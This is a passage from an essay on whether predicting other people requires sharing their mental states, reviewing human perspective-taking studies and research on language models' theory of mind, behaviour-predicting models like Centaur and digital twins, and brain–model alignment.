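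I think the studies are weaker evidence about understanding other minds than either Milton's supporters or his critics might hope. To retell a story, you have to follow and remember it, but you don't have to know what the teller thinks or wants. The researchers also didn't ask people to predict each other. A mismatch between minds could matter a lot when an autistic man has to guess why his manager is annoyed, but hardly at all when he repeats a story about a bear.

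### Imagining being someone else

Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested whether following the common advice to imagine another person's perspective helps people judge more accurately. They first asked 336 people to predict the results of such experiments, and about two-thirds expected that it would.

In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers from very little information. They named emotions from faces, eyes or postures, and tried to spot fake smiles and lies. Half got no special instructions, while the others tried to adopt the stranger's perspective "as if you were that person". The second group took longer but were less accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. The effect wasn't consistent across experiments, so perspective-taking may not do much harm, but there was no sign that it helped.

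In another nine experiments, people, many of them couples, predicted each other's views and tastes, for example in films, jokes or household activities. Imagining the other's perspective didn't help here either.

Imagining being the other person did help in one kind of task. Participants read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. While she is out, her sister moves it to a red one. People who imagined being Vicki were less likely to expect her to look in the red container, where they knew the violin was. So imagining can stop you from assuming that others know what you know. But that improves your prediction only if the other person sees things differently. Couples often have similar opinions, so assuming that your husband agrees with you can be a good guess.

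In the final experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's opinions on 20 statements, using a seven-point scale. Some used whatever method they liked. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it, and others first spent five minutes asking their partner about half or all of the statements.

| Method | Average error, in points | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought were exactly right |
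|---|---|---|---|
| Any method they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagining being their partner | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asking about half the statements | 1.15 to 1.21 | 6.4 to 7.4 | 13.5 to 14.5 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Asking worked much better than imagining, even though the couples had been together for ten years on average. People who asked about half the statements improved only on that half. Everyone greatly overestimated how many answers they had got right. In a later review, *Through a looking glass darkly*, Epley and Eyal conclude that asking is the most widely effective way to understand someone more accurately, and that imagining that person's perspective helps only in very specific circumstances.

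### Is imagining a fair test of resonance?

These experiments mainly tested deliberate simulation. A wife who spends five minutes writing about her husband's day isn't in contact with him as she writes, so her state can't follow his. A defender of resonance could say that writing about his day is a poor substitute for spending an evening with him.

The comparison is also less clear than it looks, because people may take the other person's perspective without being told to. When Eyal and colleagues asked participants how hard they had tried to do so, those without instructions gave average ratings between about 4 and 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The experiments therefore show that trying harder doesn't help, but not how well people would do if they couldn't take another's perspective at all. People who have never felt pain or moved their faces provide better evidence on that question.

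In some extra conditions that came closer to resonance, Eyal and colleagues told some participants to copy the expressions they saw, empathise with the person in the picture or consult their own feelings. None of these instructions significantly improved accuracy, and consulting their own feelings made people less accurate. But copying was tested in only two experiments and the other instructions in one each, and a photograph or short video can't respond as a friend does. Still, if catching someone's feeling were a good way to identify it, copying their expression should have helped at least a little.

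People who asked their partners improved only on the statements they discussed, so they seem to have simply learned the answers. But the statements were unrelated by design, so even a real grasp of how a partner thinks might not have helped with the rest. A defender of resonance might still count the success of asking as support, since asking is contact with another person through words. Couples who discussed all the statements also gave more similar opinions afterwards than couples who used any method they liked, so talking may have brought their views closer.

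A fairer test would separate contact from information. One friend could spend an evening with Anna while another watches a recording of it, and both could then predict what she will do in a situation where neither has seen her. If the friend who was there did better, contact would have added something the recording left out. None of the perspective-taking experiments made this kind of comparison.

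### What the cases rule out

The cases show that people can recognise a state in others, and predict much of what they will do because of it, without being able to enter it themselves. This refutes the strong version of Rizzolatti's proposal, in which only motor matching gives an immediate grasp of what someone is doing. If understanding means prediction or explanation, it also refutes the identity claim, that understanding consists in sharing the state. A few such people are enough to refute these claims, but the samples are too small to show how well most people in their position manage, or how much everyone else relies on sharing states.

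The fragility claim has better support. People born without arms had trouble with the dot displays, and people who can't feel pain underestimated other people's pain when they couldn't see a face. Sharing the state seems to be a useful backup when the usual signs are missing. But some of the more empathic patients in Danziger's study apparently managed without it, so having felt pain isn't the only possible backup.

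None of this shows that people can know what an experience is like without having had it. Someone who has never felt pain may correctly rate the pain of a dentist's drill at nine out of ten without knowing what that pain feels like.

Defenders of the resonance view can also reasonably reply that these people still share most of their mental machinery with those they understand. A woman who has never felt pain has been frightened, exhausted and ill. *Pain suffering and the self* notes that people like her can feel distress when they see an injured body, so she may share the part of pain that makes it matter. A man born without arms still wants to drink, and may pick up the glass with his foot. Vannuscorps and Caramazza report that when people like him watch a hand action, their brains activate areas that control the feet and mouth. They think this happens only after the viewer has recognised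 the action, so it can't explain the recognition. But it does mean the man can connect what he sees with something he could do himself.

The reply saves the view by making its requirement much weaker. To understand another person, you need only have wants, fears and beliefs that work roughly as hers do, without entering her state. This is close to Heal's position, and it allows for a great deal of ordinary inference. The weaker view is also hard to test on people, because anyone who can take part in an experiment has wants, fears and beliefs.

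## Tests of AI models trained on human behaviour

Researchers may be able to use language models, but not human volunteers, to test whether people's behaviour can be predicted without sharing their states. The models learned about people from text and may have no wants or fears of their own to draw on. Researchers can give them the same stories, games and questionnaires that they give to volunteers, and can change the questions until they differ from the text the models were trained on.

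Language models come closer than anything else to a pure behavioural model of people in general, but they are an imperfect example. If you had only watched Anna, you might know that she left a party early. From her diary, you might also learn that the band had started playing her husband's favourite song, and that she felt foolish for minding. Language models learn from a huge amount of writing like this, including diaries, novels and letters to advice columns. They have no access to the feelings themselves, but they learn from people's explanations of their own behaviour, which a list of accepted and refused invitations leaves out. Developers also train most models further to give answers that people approve of, so an answer may be cautious or polite when a bare prediction would not be.

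### Sam and the bag of popcorn

Psychologists use stories like this one to test whether young children can attribute a false belief to someone else. A bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The psychologist asks the child what Sam believes is in the bag. To answer correctly, the child has to set aside their own knowledge that it contains popcorn.

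Early language models did poorly on such stories. *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (2022) found that GPT-3's answers depended less than people's on what a character knew. In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that newer models passed, and suggested that theory of mind might have emerged as a by-product of learning language. The models could have memorised published tests, so a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new ones, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. GPT-4 passed 75% of them, about as many as six-year-old children do.

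In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to Kosinski's stories and gave the altered versions to GPT-3.5, the best-performing model in Kosinski's first report. The table shows how GPT-3.5 completed a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag.

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
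| Sam cannot read | 98% |
| A friend she believes has told her it contains popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

"Chocolate" is right only in the first row. The model's answers were also inconsistent. When Ullman wrote that Sam was delighted to find the transparent bag and asked what Sam loves eating, the model favoured popcorn. It had favoured chocolate when he accidentally typed a double space in the middle of the story, a change that has no bearing on Sam's mind.

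Ullman argued that failures like these should count for more than a good average. If a machine can do 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 but not 213 × 261, it has probably memorised some answers without learning to multiply. *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023) gives a similar example. ChatGPT correctly predicted where Natalie would look for her ring if someone moved it while she was out of the room, but got it wrong when she stayed in the room, which ought to be easier.

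Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, compared models with people on several kinds of test, and wrote new items in case the models had seen the old ones. Both models and people were almost perfect on ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 was better than people at understanding hints and irony but worse at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Lisa visits Jill and calls Jill's new curtains horrible. Asked whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story didn't make this clear. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time, so its low score came from caution. LLaMA2, a model from Meta, scored higher than people on the same test, apparently because it tended to answer that the speaker didn't know, regardless of what the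 story implied.

Strachan and colleagues also gave 757 people altered stories like Ullman's, and they failed half of them. Ullman had assumed that anyone with a theory of mind would find these alterations trivial. The models did worse than the people, but a model that fails one of these stories may be making a mistake that people make too.

### What went wrong with the transparent container

A wrong answer about Sam could mean that the model can't work out what someone believes, or that it missed something simpler. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) tried to find out which in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*. In one of their stories, a woman is delighted to find a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam", and the model has to say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They added one piece of information at a time to see which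 would correct GPT-4's answers.

| Added to the story | Correct answers from GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | 20% |
| She looks at it | 40% |
| She looks at it and recognises what the label says | 27% |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 56% |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 90% |

GPT-4 apparently didn't connect looking at a transparent container with recognising what it holds. Pi and colleagues conclude that the model was doing more than matching patterns but lacked common-sense knowledge that the story took for granted. Adding that the woman recognised the ice cream helps a great deal, but perhaps too much, because it reveals most of what she believes and leaves little to infer.

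### Newer models on altered stories

Models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer have since done much better. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote new stories modelled on Ullman's, since newer models might have trained on his originals. They tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini, all from 2025. The models gave mostly correct answers about a see-through shoebox, a misleading label that the character wrote himself, and a warning from a trusted friend. Claude did better with reasoning switched on than off.

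Every model failed on two alterations. In one, Adu puts a flower in a transparent bag of water and goes to school, and Lin moves it to an aquarium. In the other, Adu leaves the flower on a chest, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should see the flower at once, but the models mostly answered that he would look where he had left it. Claude's reasoning summary described the second story as "a classic false belief task". It would have been one if Adu had put the flower inside the chest. De Haan and colleagues suggest that noticing this difference requires picturing the room.

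The wording of the stories may partly explain Claude's answer. Ullman's version of the second alteration states that the character looks around the room after coming in. The new version leaves this out and adds only that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. A sensible reader could answer "on the chest", meaning where Adu would look first. De Haan and colleagues used very few stories and didn't give them to people, so nobody knows how many people would have answered as Claude did.

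One ambiguous sentence is a less likely explanation for a broader set of results that de Haan and colleagues take from earlier work. On a large collection of reworded stories about moved objects, OpenAI's o1-preview was right about every character who had a false belief, but about only 36% of those whose belief was true. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, showed the opposite pattern, with 39% right for false beliefs and 81% for true ones. A model that tends to expect the character to be mistaken has probably learned how psychologists usually write test stories, rather than how the people in them would behave.

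Recent models sometimes did better than people tested on the same tasks. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) examines whether models can plan and act to give someone a particular belief. On its false-belief tasks, people succeeded a little more than half the time. GPT-5's success rate was about 25 percentage points higher, while those of Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about 18 and 21 points lower. Because models released within months of one another scored both above and below people, a general claim that language models do or don't have human-level theory of mind would be wrong about some of them.

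Games can test how well a model predicts others' behaviour without using a story. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used a game in which an employee decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. The employer was a computer program designed to anticipate the employee's choices. As the employee, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did over 150 rounds. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with the moves renamed J, Q and Z, it did better than people and adjusted to opponents that looked further ahead.

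The comparison favoured the models, because people had only three or four seconds to choose, while the models received a written history of the game every time. The opponents were also algorithms, so a player could win without understanding anything about people. Payoffs also don't closely reflect how well a player predicts its opponent. When Sohail and colleagues told models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own, every model they tested this way earned more, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse.

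### Matching the answer and matching the process

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, argue that researchers disagree partly because some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches its answers by the same kind of computation. Most of the favourable evidence concerns the answers, while most of the unfavourable evidence tries to address the computation by changing the test story and showing that the model's answers go wrong.

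Hu and colleagues compare this with multiplication. A lookup table, like Block's table of conversations, can return the right product for every pair of numbers anyone has entered. Each time it fails, an engineer can add the missing pair, which raises the table's score although it still can't multiply. Something similar can happen when companies train a model on the questions that exposed its mistakes. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend models that stay fixed after release, and tests where the training cases and the new cases differ on the surface but depend on the same principle.

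They also warn that people and models can fail altered stories for irrelevant reasons. A story with a transparent bag tests physical reasoning as well as reasoning about beliefs, and the longer and odder a story gets, the more it tests memory and patience. They therefore advise testing people on every altered story too.

A model could work out Sam's belief about the bag in a way no human does and still be right in every variation of the story. Correct answers in unfamiliar cases would show that the model had learned something general, but not whether it had learned the same thing people do. Generality is what matters for the fragility claim, which holds that understanding without shared states fails in unfamiliar cases.

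### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to build one model that could predict human choices in any psychology experiment. They gathered 160 experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over ten million choices, and wrote each one out as text, including the instructions and what each participant saw and did. They then trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B to predict the choices. This brings Centaur closer than Llama to a pure behavioural model, since a record of which button someone pressed doesn't describe how they felt. But Centaur still started with everything Llama had learned from ordinary writing.

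Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than the specialised models psychologists had built for particular experiments. Binz and colleagues also tested it on three kinds of unfamiliar task. They changed the story around a game Centaur had trained on, replacing spaceships with magic carpets. They added a third option to a two-option gambling game, and they gave it problems in logical reasoning, a subject missing from its training data. Centaur still predicted people's responses well in all three.

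These were real but fairly mild distribution shifts. In every case a volunteer read instructions and picked from a few options, usually for a small payment. Centaur could succeed in all of these cases and still fail to predict how the same volunteer would respond to a rent increase.

In 2025 Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur was using the instructions. They removed the instructions from some of the experiments, and in another test replaced them with an order to always answer "J". On some tasks Centaur still predicted the participants' original choices better than the specialised models did. Liu and Ding concluded that it had learned statistical patterns in the answers without properly understanding the tasks.

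Removing the instructions is the weaker of these tests, because people's choices depend on their earlier choices. You could often guess a gambler's next bet from his last ten without knowing the rules of the game. The order to answer "J" looks more damaging, since a person who received it would press J, but the participants never received it. The text after the order showed them choosing other letters, so a reader might reasonably conclude that they were ignoring it and would go on doing so. Centaur also usually did best with the real instructions, so they had some effect. A cleaner test would give new volunteers the strange instructions and check whether Centaur predicts their choices.

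Binz and colleagues also proposed Centaur as a candidate for a unified theory of human cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) says they infer some match in mechanism from a match in behaviour, and raises theoretical objections to that inference. The distinction Hu and colleagues draw applies here too, because even perfect prediction of ten million choices would not show how the volunteers made them.

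### Digital twins of named people

Centaur predicts what participants in an experiment will do. Some researchers have also tried to build language models, which they call digital twins, that answer as a particular person would.

In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave a language model each person's transcript. The model then answered questions from the General Social Survey, an American poll, as that person. It matched people's answers 85% as well as they matched their own answers two weeks later. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a larger set of simulated people, or "twins", built from over 2,000 people's answers to more than 500 questions. On questions not used to build them, the twins gave the same answers as the people they simulated 72% of the time. That is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers, which implies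 that people repeated them about 82% of the time.

Twenty-three researchers then tested the Twin-2K-500 twins on new studies from their own fields. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that the twins "largely failed to faithfully mimic human responses", although they did better in some fields and for some individuals. Across the studies, the correlation between a twin's answers and those of the person it modelled averaged only about 0.2.

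These figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Suppose 75 of 100 people agree with a statement, and all 100 of their twins agree with it. The twins match 75% of their originals, but their answers don't show which 25 people disagree. If people repeat their own answers 82% of the time, the twins' relative accuracy is 75 divided by 82, or 91%, which is higher than either published figure. A correlation measures whether the twins of people who agree more strongly also agree more strongly, so these uniform twins would get no credit. Such twins may be good enough for predicting how a town will vote, but on whether Anna will come to dinner, they give you only what you could have guessed about any widow.

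The questions differed as well. Someone who talks about her life for two hours will probably mention politics, religion and family, which the General Social Survey also covers. The new studies covered whatever interested the 23 researchers. Some of the drop may therefore be a real failure on unfamiliar questions. But Park's twins were also based on interviews, while the others were based on questionnaires, so it is unclear from this comparison how much of the drop came from unfamiliar questions.

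No twin can predict the part of an answer that a person wouldn't repeat. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that this noise limits how closely any twin could match its original. In the simplest statistical model, if people's answers on two occasions correlate at *r*, a twin that had captured everything stable about them would correlate with their answers at √*r*. With *r* at 0.64, the ceiling would be 0.8. Noise alone could limit such a twin to a correlation of 0.2 only if *r* were 0.04, meaning that people's answers hardly resembled their earlier ones. So noise explains some of the shortfall, but surely not most of it.

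The twins' mistakes about well-known human quirks are more informative. People's estimates tend to stay close to a number they have just heard, and the twins reproduced this when the researchers asked about the height of the tallest redwood. People also tend to persist with something because they have already paid for it (the sunk cost fallacy), but the twins showed the reverse. In another experiment, every twin approved of the decision it was judging, whichever version it read, and the researchers wonder whether twins trust doctors more than people do.

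The twins' errors about sunk costs suggest that they were predicting from a theory, by the argument that Stich and Nichols made about lottery tickets. But the sunk cost fallacy is widely covered in textbooks, so the model's training data almost certainly included descriptions of it. The model may also have learned that sensible people avoid the mistake, and answered as they would. The success with redwoods is no easier to interpret, because nobody outside the companies can check whether the training data included the classic experiments.

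*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* adds that tests on existing data can't show how twins would do with new kinds of question or future interventions. Peng and Toubia (2026) describe their platform for running such tests in *ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations*, and call the twins' predictive record so far "mixed". There is also no good human comparison. People's consistency with themselves is a very high standard, and it would be fairer to compare the twins with a stranger who had read the same transcript, or with a friend. The couples in Eyal and colleagues' experiment used a seven-point scale, so their scores can't be compared with the twins' 72%.

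### A taxi model that can't cope with detours

When a model of a person makes a wrong prediction, it is hard to tell whether the model or the question was bad, because nobody knows the true rules of a mind. The street map of Manhattan is known, so a model of it can be checked. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained small networks, of the same type as GPT-2, on records of taxi journeys. Each record gave the start, the destination and a list of turns, and the network learned to predict the next turn. The training data included no maps or written descriptions of New York. The network was therefore a much purer behavioural model than any language model, though it had to infer the layout of a city rather than the workings of a mind.

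The networks gave valid routes nearly every time. Vafa and colleagues then tested how they handled detours. At random points, the researchers replaced the network's chosen turn with another legal one that still left a route to the destination, and let the network continue from there. Replacing just 1% of turns cut one network's share of valid routes from nearly all to about two-thirds. The map that the researchers reconstructed from another network's answers looked, in the words of a later paper, "more like spaghetti" than like Manhattan.

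One of the networks held up better than the rest, so this was a less clear case of good behaviour without understanding than it had looked. That network had trained on random routes through the streets, while the others had trained on short or nearly short ones. A driver who always takes the best route shows little about the streets he avoids, so an observer needs to see varied routes, much as the theorems on prediction under distribution shift would suggest.

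Two later studies revisited the question. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that much deeper networks did substantially better. It also changed the test journeys so that they didn't require longer planning than the training had, since a network could represent the streets accurately and still plan badly. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) examined the network trained on random wanderings and found what it calls a "highly faithful internal map" of Manhattan. Changing the map's contents changed the network's route, which showed that the network was using the map. The errors therefore had to come from something else, such as how the network tracked its position.

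At least one network had therefore learned the hidden structure from behaviour alone, as Takens's theorem allows, even though its behaviour suggested otherwise. A driver who knew Manhattan perfectly would give equally bad directions if he lost track of which corner he was on. Collecting more bad directions could not have shown whether the network hadn't learned the streets or had lost track of its position. Vafa and colleagues' detours are still a fair test of whether to follow the network's directions, but they don't reliably show what it had learned about the streets.

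### Whether missing states explain the failures

These systems can't all have failed because they have never been in the states they are predicting, though a defender of resonance could say so. In the Manhattan case, there was no state of mind to share. It is also a poor explanation for the false-belief stories, since people have beliefs and still failed half of the altered versions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes ExploreToM, a program that searches for stories in which beliefs are especially hard to track. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance on them, but further training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points. The training shouldn't have helped that much if the models lacked some state that the task required. They may partly have learned patterns specific to one program's stories, so the gain is better evidence that they lacked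 practice than that they now understand belief.

The sunk cost result better supports the view that understanding another mind requires sharing its states. A language model has never sat through a dull play because it had paid for the ticket. If you have to feel the pull to stay in order to predict it, a twin should make errors here. But people make errors in similar cases, as the mug owners did, even though they have human feelings to draw on.

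To tell whether a language model predicts a person poorly because it lacks the relevant states or because it lacks data, researchers would have to give the model and human predictors the same record of a stranger. Both would then predict his behaviour, first in ordinary circumstances and then in a situation the record doesn't cover. If they did equally well in ordinary circumstances but the people did much better in the new situation, that would be evidence for the fragility claim. The evidence would be stronger if the people who had been through the new situation themselves did best. None of the experiments on digital twins included human predictors of this kind.

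## Whether people and language models reach similar internal states

A language model has never sat through a dull play, but it has learned from what many people wrote about doing so. Learning to predict their words may have given it internal states like the ones that led people to write them. If so, people and AI systems could understand each other by sharing states, and language models would be poor examples of prediction without shared states. Researchers have looked for such states by comparing the internal activity of language models with recordings of the human brain.

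### Predicting a brain from a language model

*Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) uses a typical version of the method:

1. Seven people listen to autobiographical stories in an fMRI scanner.
2. The researchers give the same words to a language model. The model processes each word in a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers, which the researchers record.
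3. They line up these lists with the brain scans. To allow for fMRI's lag, they include copies of the lists delayed by about two to eight seconds.
4. For each small cube of brain, called a voxel, they look for weights that turn the model's numbers, *a*, into the voxel's activity: predicted activity = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … The usual technique, ridge regression, penalises large weights so that the rule is less likely to fit noise.
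5. They find the weights using nine stories and then predict the voxel's activity during a tenth. The score is the correlation between the prediction and the recording.

Researchers often compare the score with a noise ceiling, which estimates how well a perfect model could score given the noise in the recordings. A correlation of 0.3 is poor if the ceiling is 0.9, but about as high as possible if the ceiling is 0.3.

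A high score means that the model's state contains information that correlates with brain activity. It doesn't show that the model and the brain use this information in the same way. If a voxel responded more when people spoke faster, any model whose state reflected the rate of speech would predict the voxel's response well. The researchers also fit separate weights for each voxel, so the model can score well without being organised like a brain.

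### The early results and a simpler explanation

In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues tested how well 43 models predicted three sets of brain recordings. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, did best overall, and on one set it did as well as the estimated noise in the data allowed. Models that were better at predicting the next word also predicted the recordings better, which the researchers took as evidence that people understand language partly by predicting it. In 2022 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues found that the match between brain activity and language models was strongest about 400 milliseconds after a word began.

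Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, reanalysed the three sets of recordings from 2021. They found that Schrimpf's team had shuffled the data before dividing it into a part for finding the weights and a part for testing them. In one experiment, people read passages of three or four sentences, so the team often tested the weights on a sentence after using its neighbours to find them. Brain activity at one moment resembles activity a few seconds later, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. Similarly, you could guess Anna's mood at noon from her mood at eleven and at one, without knowing anything about her day.

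To find out how much this mattered, Hadidi and colleagues built a model that represented only which sentences, words or moments were close together, and nothing about the words themselves. With shuffled train-test splits, it predicted brain activity about as well as GPT-2 XL or better. When they instead held out whole passages, sentences or stories for testing, its score fell to zero, because the test items were no longer close to any training items. GPT-2 XL's score also fell, but not to zero. They then tested how much of GPT-2 XL's remaining score a few simple features could explain.

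| Experiment | Simple features | Share of GPT-2 XL's success explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ten people read short passages | Position in the passage, number of words, and word meanings that ignore context | Over 85% |
| Five people read 52 sentences, one word at a time | Position in the sentence | Over 80% |
| Five people listened to eight stories | Time since the story began, and number of words | Nearly 100% |

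The link between how well a model predicts words and how well it predicts brain activity also disappeared, except when the comparison included simple models that ignore context. Schrimpf's team had also found that models with random weights predicted brain activity surprisingly well, and suggested that the models' design made them brain-like. The position and number of words explained over 98% of that success.

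These features may be less trivial than they sound, because a word's position could stand in for the process of understanding the sentence. In the experiment with 52 sentences, activity at many electrodes rose through each sentence, and the researchers who first reported this thought it showed people putting the meaning together. The three experiments were small, and Hadidi and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to the whole field. Nearly all the studies they reviewed that used other recordings had avoided shuffling, and studies with longer stories often find that models better at predicting words also predict brains better. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* reports that the match remains after several other checks and appears only with models trained on human language. The match is therefore probably real, but the early results exaggerated it.

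### What brains and models share

Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, asked how much of a language model's state you need to predict human brain activity. You can think of the state as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In three sets of recordings, they could predict brain activity as well with 1–3% of that number of dimensions as with the full state. For people listening to a podcast, about 20 directions in the space were enough on average. It usually took hundreds of the directions in which the model's states varied most to predict as well.

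The useful directions found with one group of listeners also worked for someone outside it, so people seem to share this part of the match. But most of the variation inside the model has no known counterpart in the brain. This may be partly because each voxel or electrode combines the activity of many neurons, so the recordings would miss a more detailed similarity.

The match between language models and the brain also seems to have more to do with language than with thought in general. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) followed models of eight sizes through training and found that their match with the brain's language areas grew mainly as they learned the rules of language. It was less closely related to their knowledge of the world and ability to reason. Early in training, models that matched the brain better also behaved more like people, but this link faded as the models became better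 than people at predicting words. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compared seven models on recordings in English, Chinese and French, and found that the match depended on the languages in a model's training data.

*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tested whether language models need to match brain activity to work well. The researchers trained models to predict brain activity badly while still predicting words well. These models became worse at other language tasks, especially those involving grammar and meaning. The researchers conclude that a model needs to match the brain to be good at language. But if brain activity carries information about grammar, a model can become worse at predicting brain activity by losing that information. The same loss would make it worse at grammar tasks, whether or not matching the brain matters in itself.

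How models handle feelings is the question most relevant to resonance. *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains* looked for the brain responses that models explained worst and found two main themes, social and emotional intelligence and common sense about the physical world. Training GPT-2 XL further on these themes improved its match to the brain responses. Current models are far more capable and may have closed much of this gap.

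Even a perfect match between brain and model on emotional sentences wouldn't show that the model shares the emotion. When two people read that Anna missed her husband, their brains may represent the meaning in similar ways without either of them missing anyone. In the experiments, people likewise listen to or read stories, and the model processes the text. The results could therefore show that people and the model represent the idea of grief in similar ways, even if the model has never grieved.

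### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Models might also come to resemble one another, and perhaps us, because they all learn about the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that capable AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They named the hypothesis after Plato, who thought the things we see are imperfect copies of an ideal reality. For example, a photograph of a beagle in the snow and the caption "a beagle in the snow" represent the same scene, so models that learned enough from either images or text might arrive at similar categories.

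Suppose you give a vision model 1,000 photographs and a language model their captions. For each photograph, you list the ten others that the vision model represents as most similar, and the ten captions that the language model represents as most similar to its caption. If three of those captions belong to photographs on the first list, the overlap is 30%. Measures like this rise as the models get larger, even though the vision model was trained without captions and the language model without pictures.

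*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) applies the hypothesis to people by treating brain activity as a third view of the same reality. If that is right, models should match the brain better if they are larger, or are trained on more tasks or on both pictures and text. But a better match in larger models would be only weak support, because larger models are also better at language, and that skill could produce the match without any convergence on reality.

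Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, objected that larger models can score higher by chance. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that a larger model usually has more layers, so researchers who compare every pair of layers and report the best have more chances of a lucky match. Gröger's team corrected for this by shuffling which items went together and measuring how much similarity remained. After the correction, measures that compare the whole arrangement of items mostly stopped rising with size. The overlap between close neighbours still rose, but the models differed in how far apart they placed those neighbours. Similarly, two people might agree that Anna's closest friends are Ben and her sister but disagree about how close she is to them.

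Researchers still disagree about the correction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove the rise in similarity with model size. They conclude that whether the whole arrangement converges is still an open question. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that a correlation between two models' states doesn't establish what either state represents. It suggests settling that by studying how a model uses its states to do a task.

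### Translating without a dictionary

If two models arrange texts in similar ways, you might be able to translate between them without knowing which of their states correspond. Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a program called vec2vec that does this for embeddings of whole passages of text. It learns from a separate collection of embeddings from each model, with no paired embeddings of the same text. You could similarly match two unlabelled maps of one country by looking for the same pattern of towns.

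For one pair of models, Jha and colleagues used vec2vec to translate a passage's embedding from the first model, then compared the result with 8,192 embeddings from the second. The closest one represented the same passage 99% of the time. Without translation, the matching embedding ranked about 4,169th on average, which is no better than chance. The test passages were new but came from the same collection as vec2vec's training data, so this wasn't a severe test of unfamiliar cases.

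This is stronger evidence of a common arrangement than a similarity score, because a translation has to find the right passage. But both models had learned to represent human writing, and models trained on similar text may represent things similarly even where the text is wrong. Nobody has used this result to translate between a language model and a brain, where the recordings are much noisier and far fewer.

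### Similar arrangements that change differently

Resonance is a similarity in how two states change over time, so it requires more than a similar arrangement of concepts. Suppose Anna and another widow each rate their sadness from 0 to 10. They agree about what every number feels like, and both start at 10. Anna's sadness falls by a tenth of its current level each day, and the other woman's by half. After a week Anna is at 4.8 and the other woman is below 0.1. Their scales are identical, but you would badly mispredict Anna's week if you based your prediction on the other woman's feelings. In the notation from earlier, they share the possible values of *x* but not the rule *f*.

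An embedding is a single point that doesn't record how a state changes, so vec2vec can't show whether two models' states change in similar ways. Research on the Platonic hypothesis has the same gap. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have tested the hypothesis on pictures and text but have hardly explored how one state leads to the next.

A few studies compare brains and language models over time. In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) used recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. MEG measured the magnetic fields their brains produced, which can change within milliseconds. For each of nine layers in a model, the researchers found how long after the start of a word it best matched brain activity. Deeper layers matched later activity. Averaged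 over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99.

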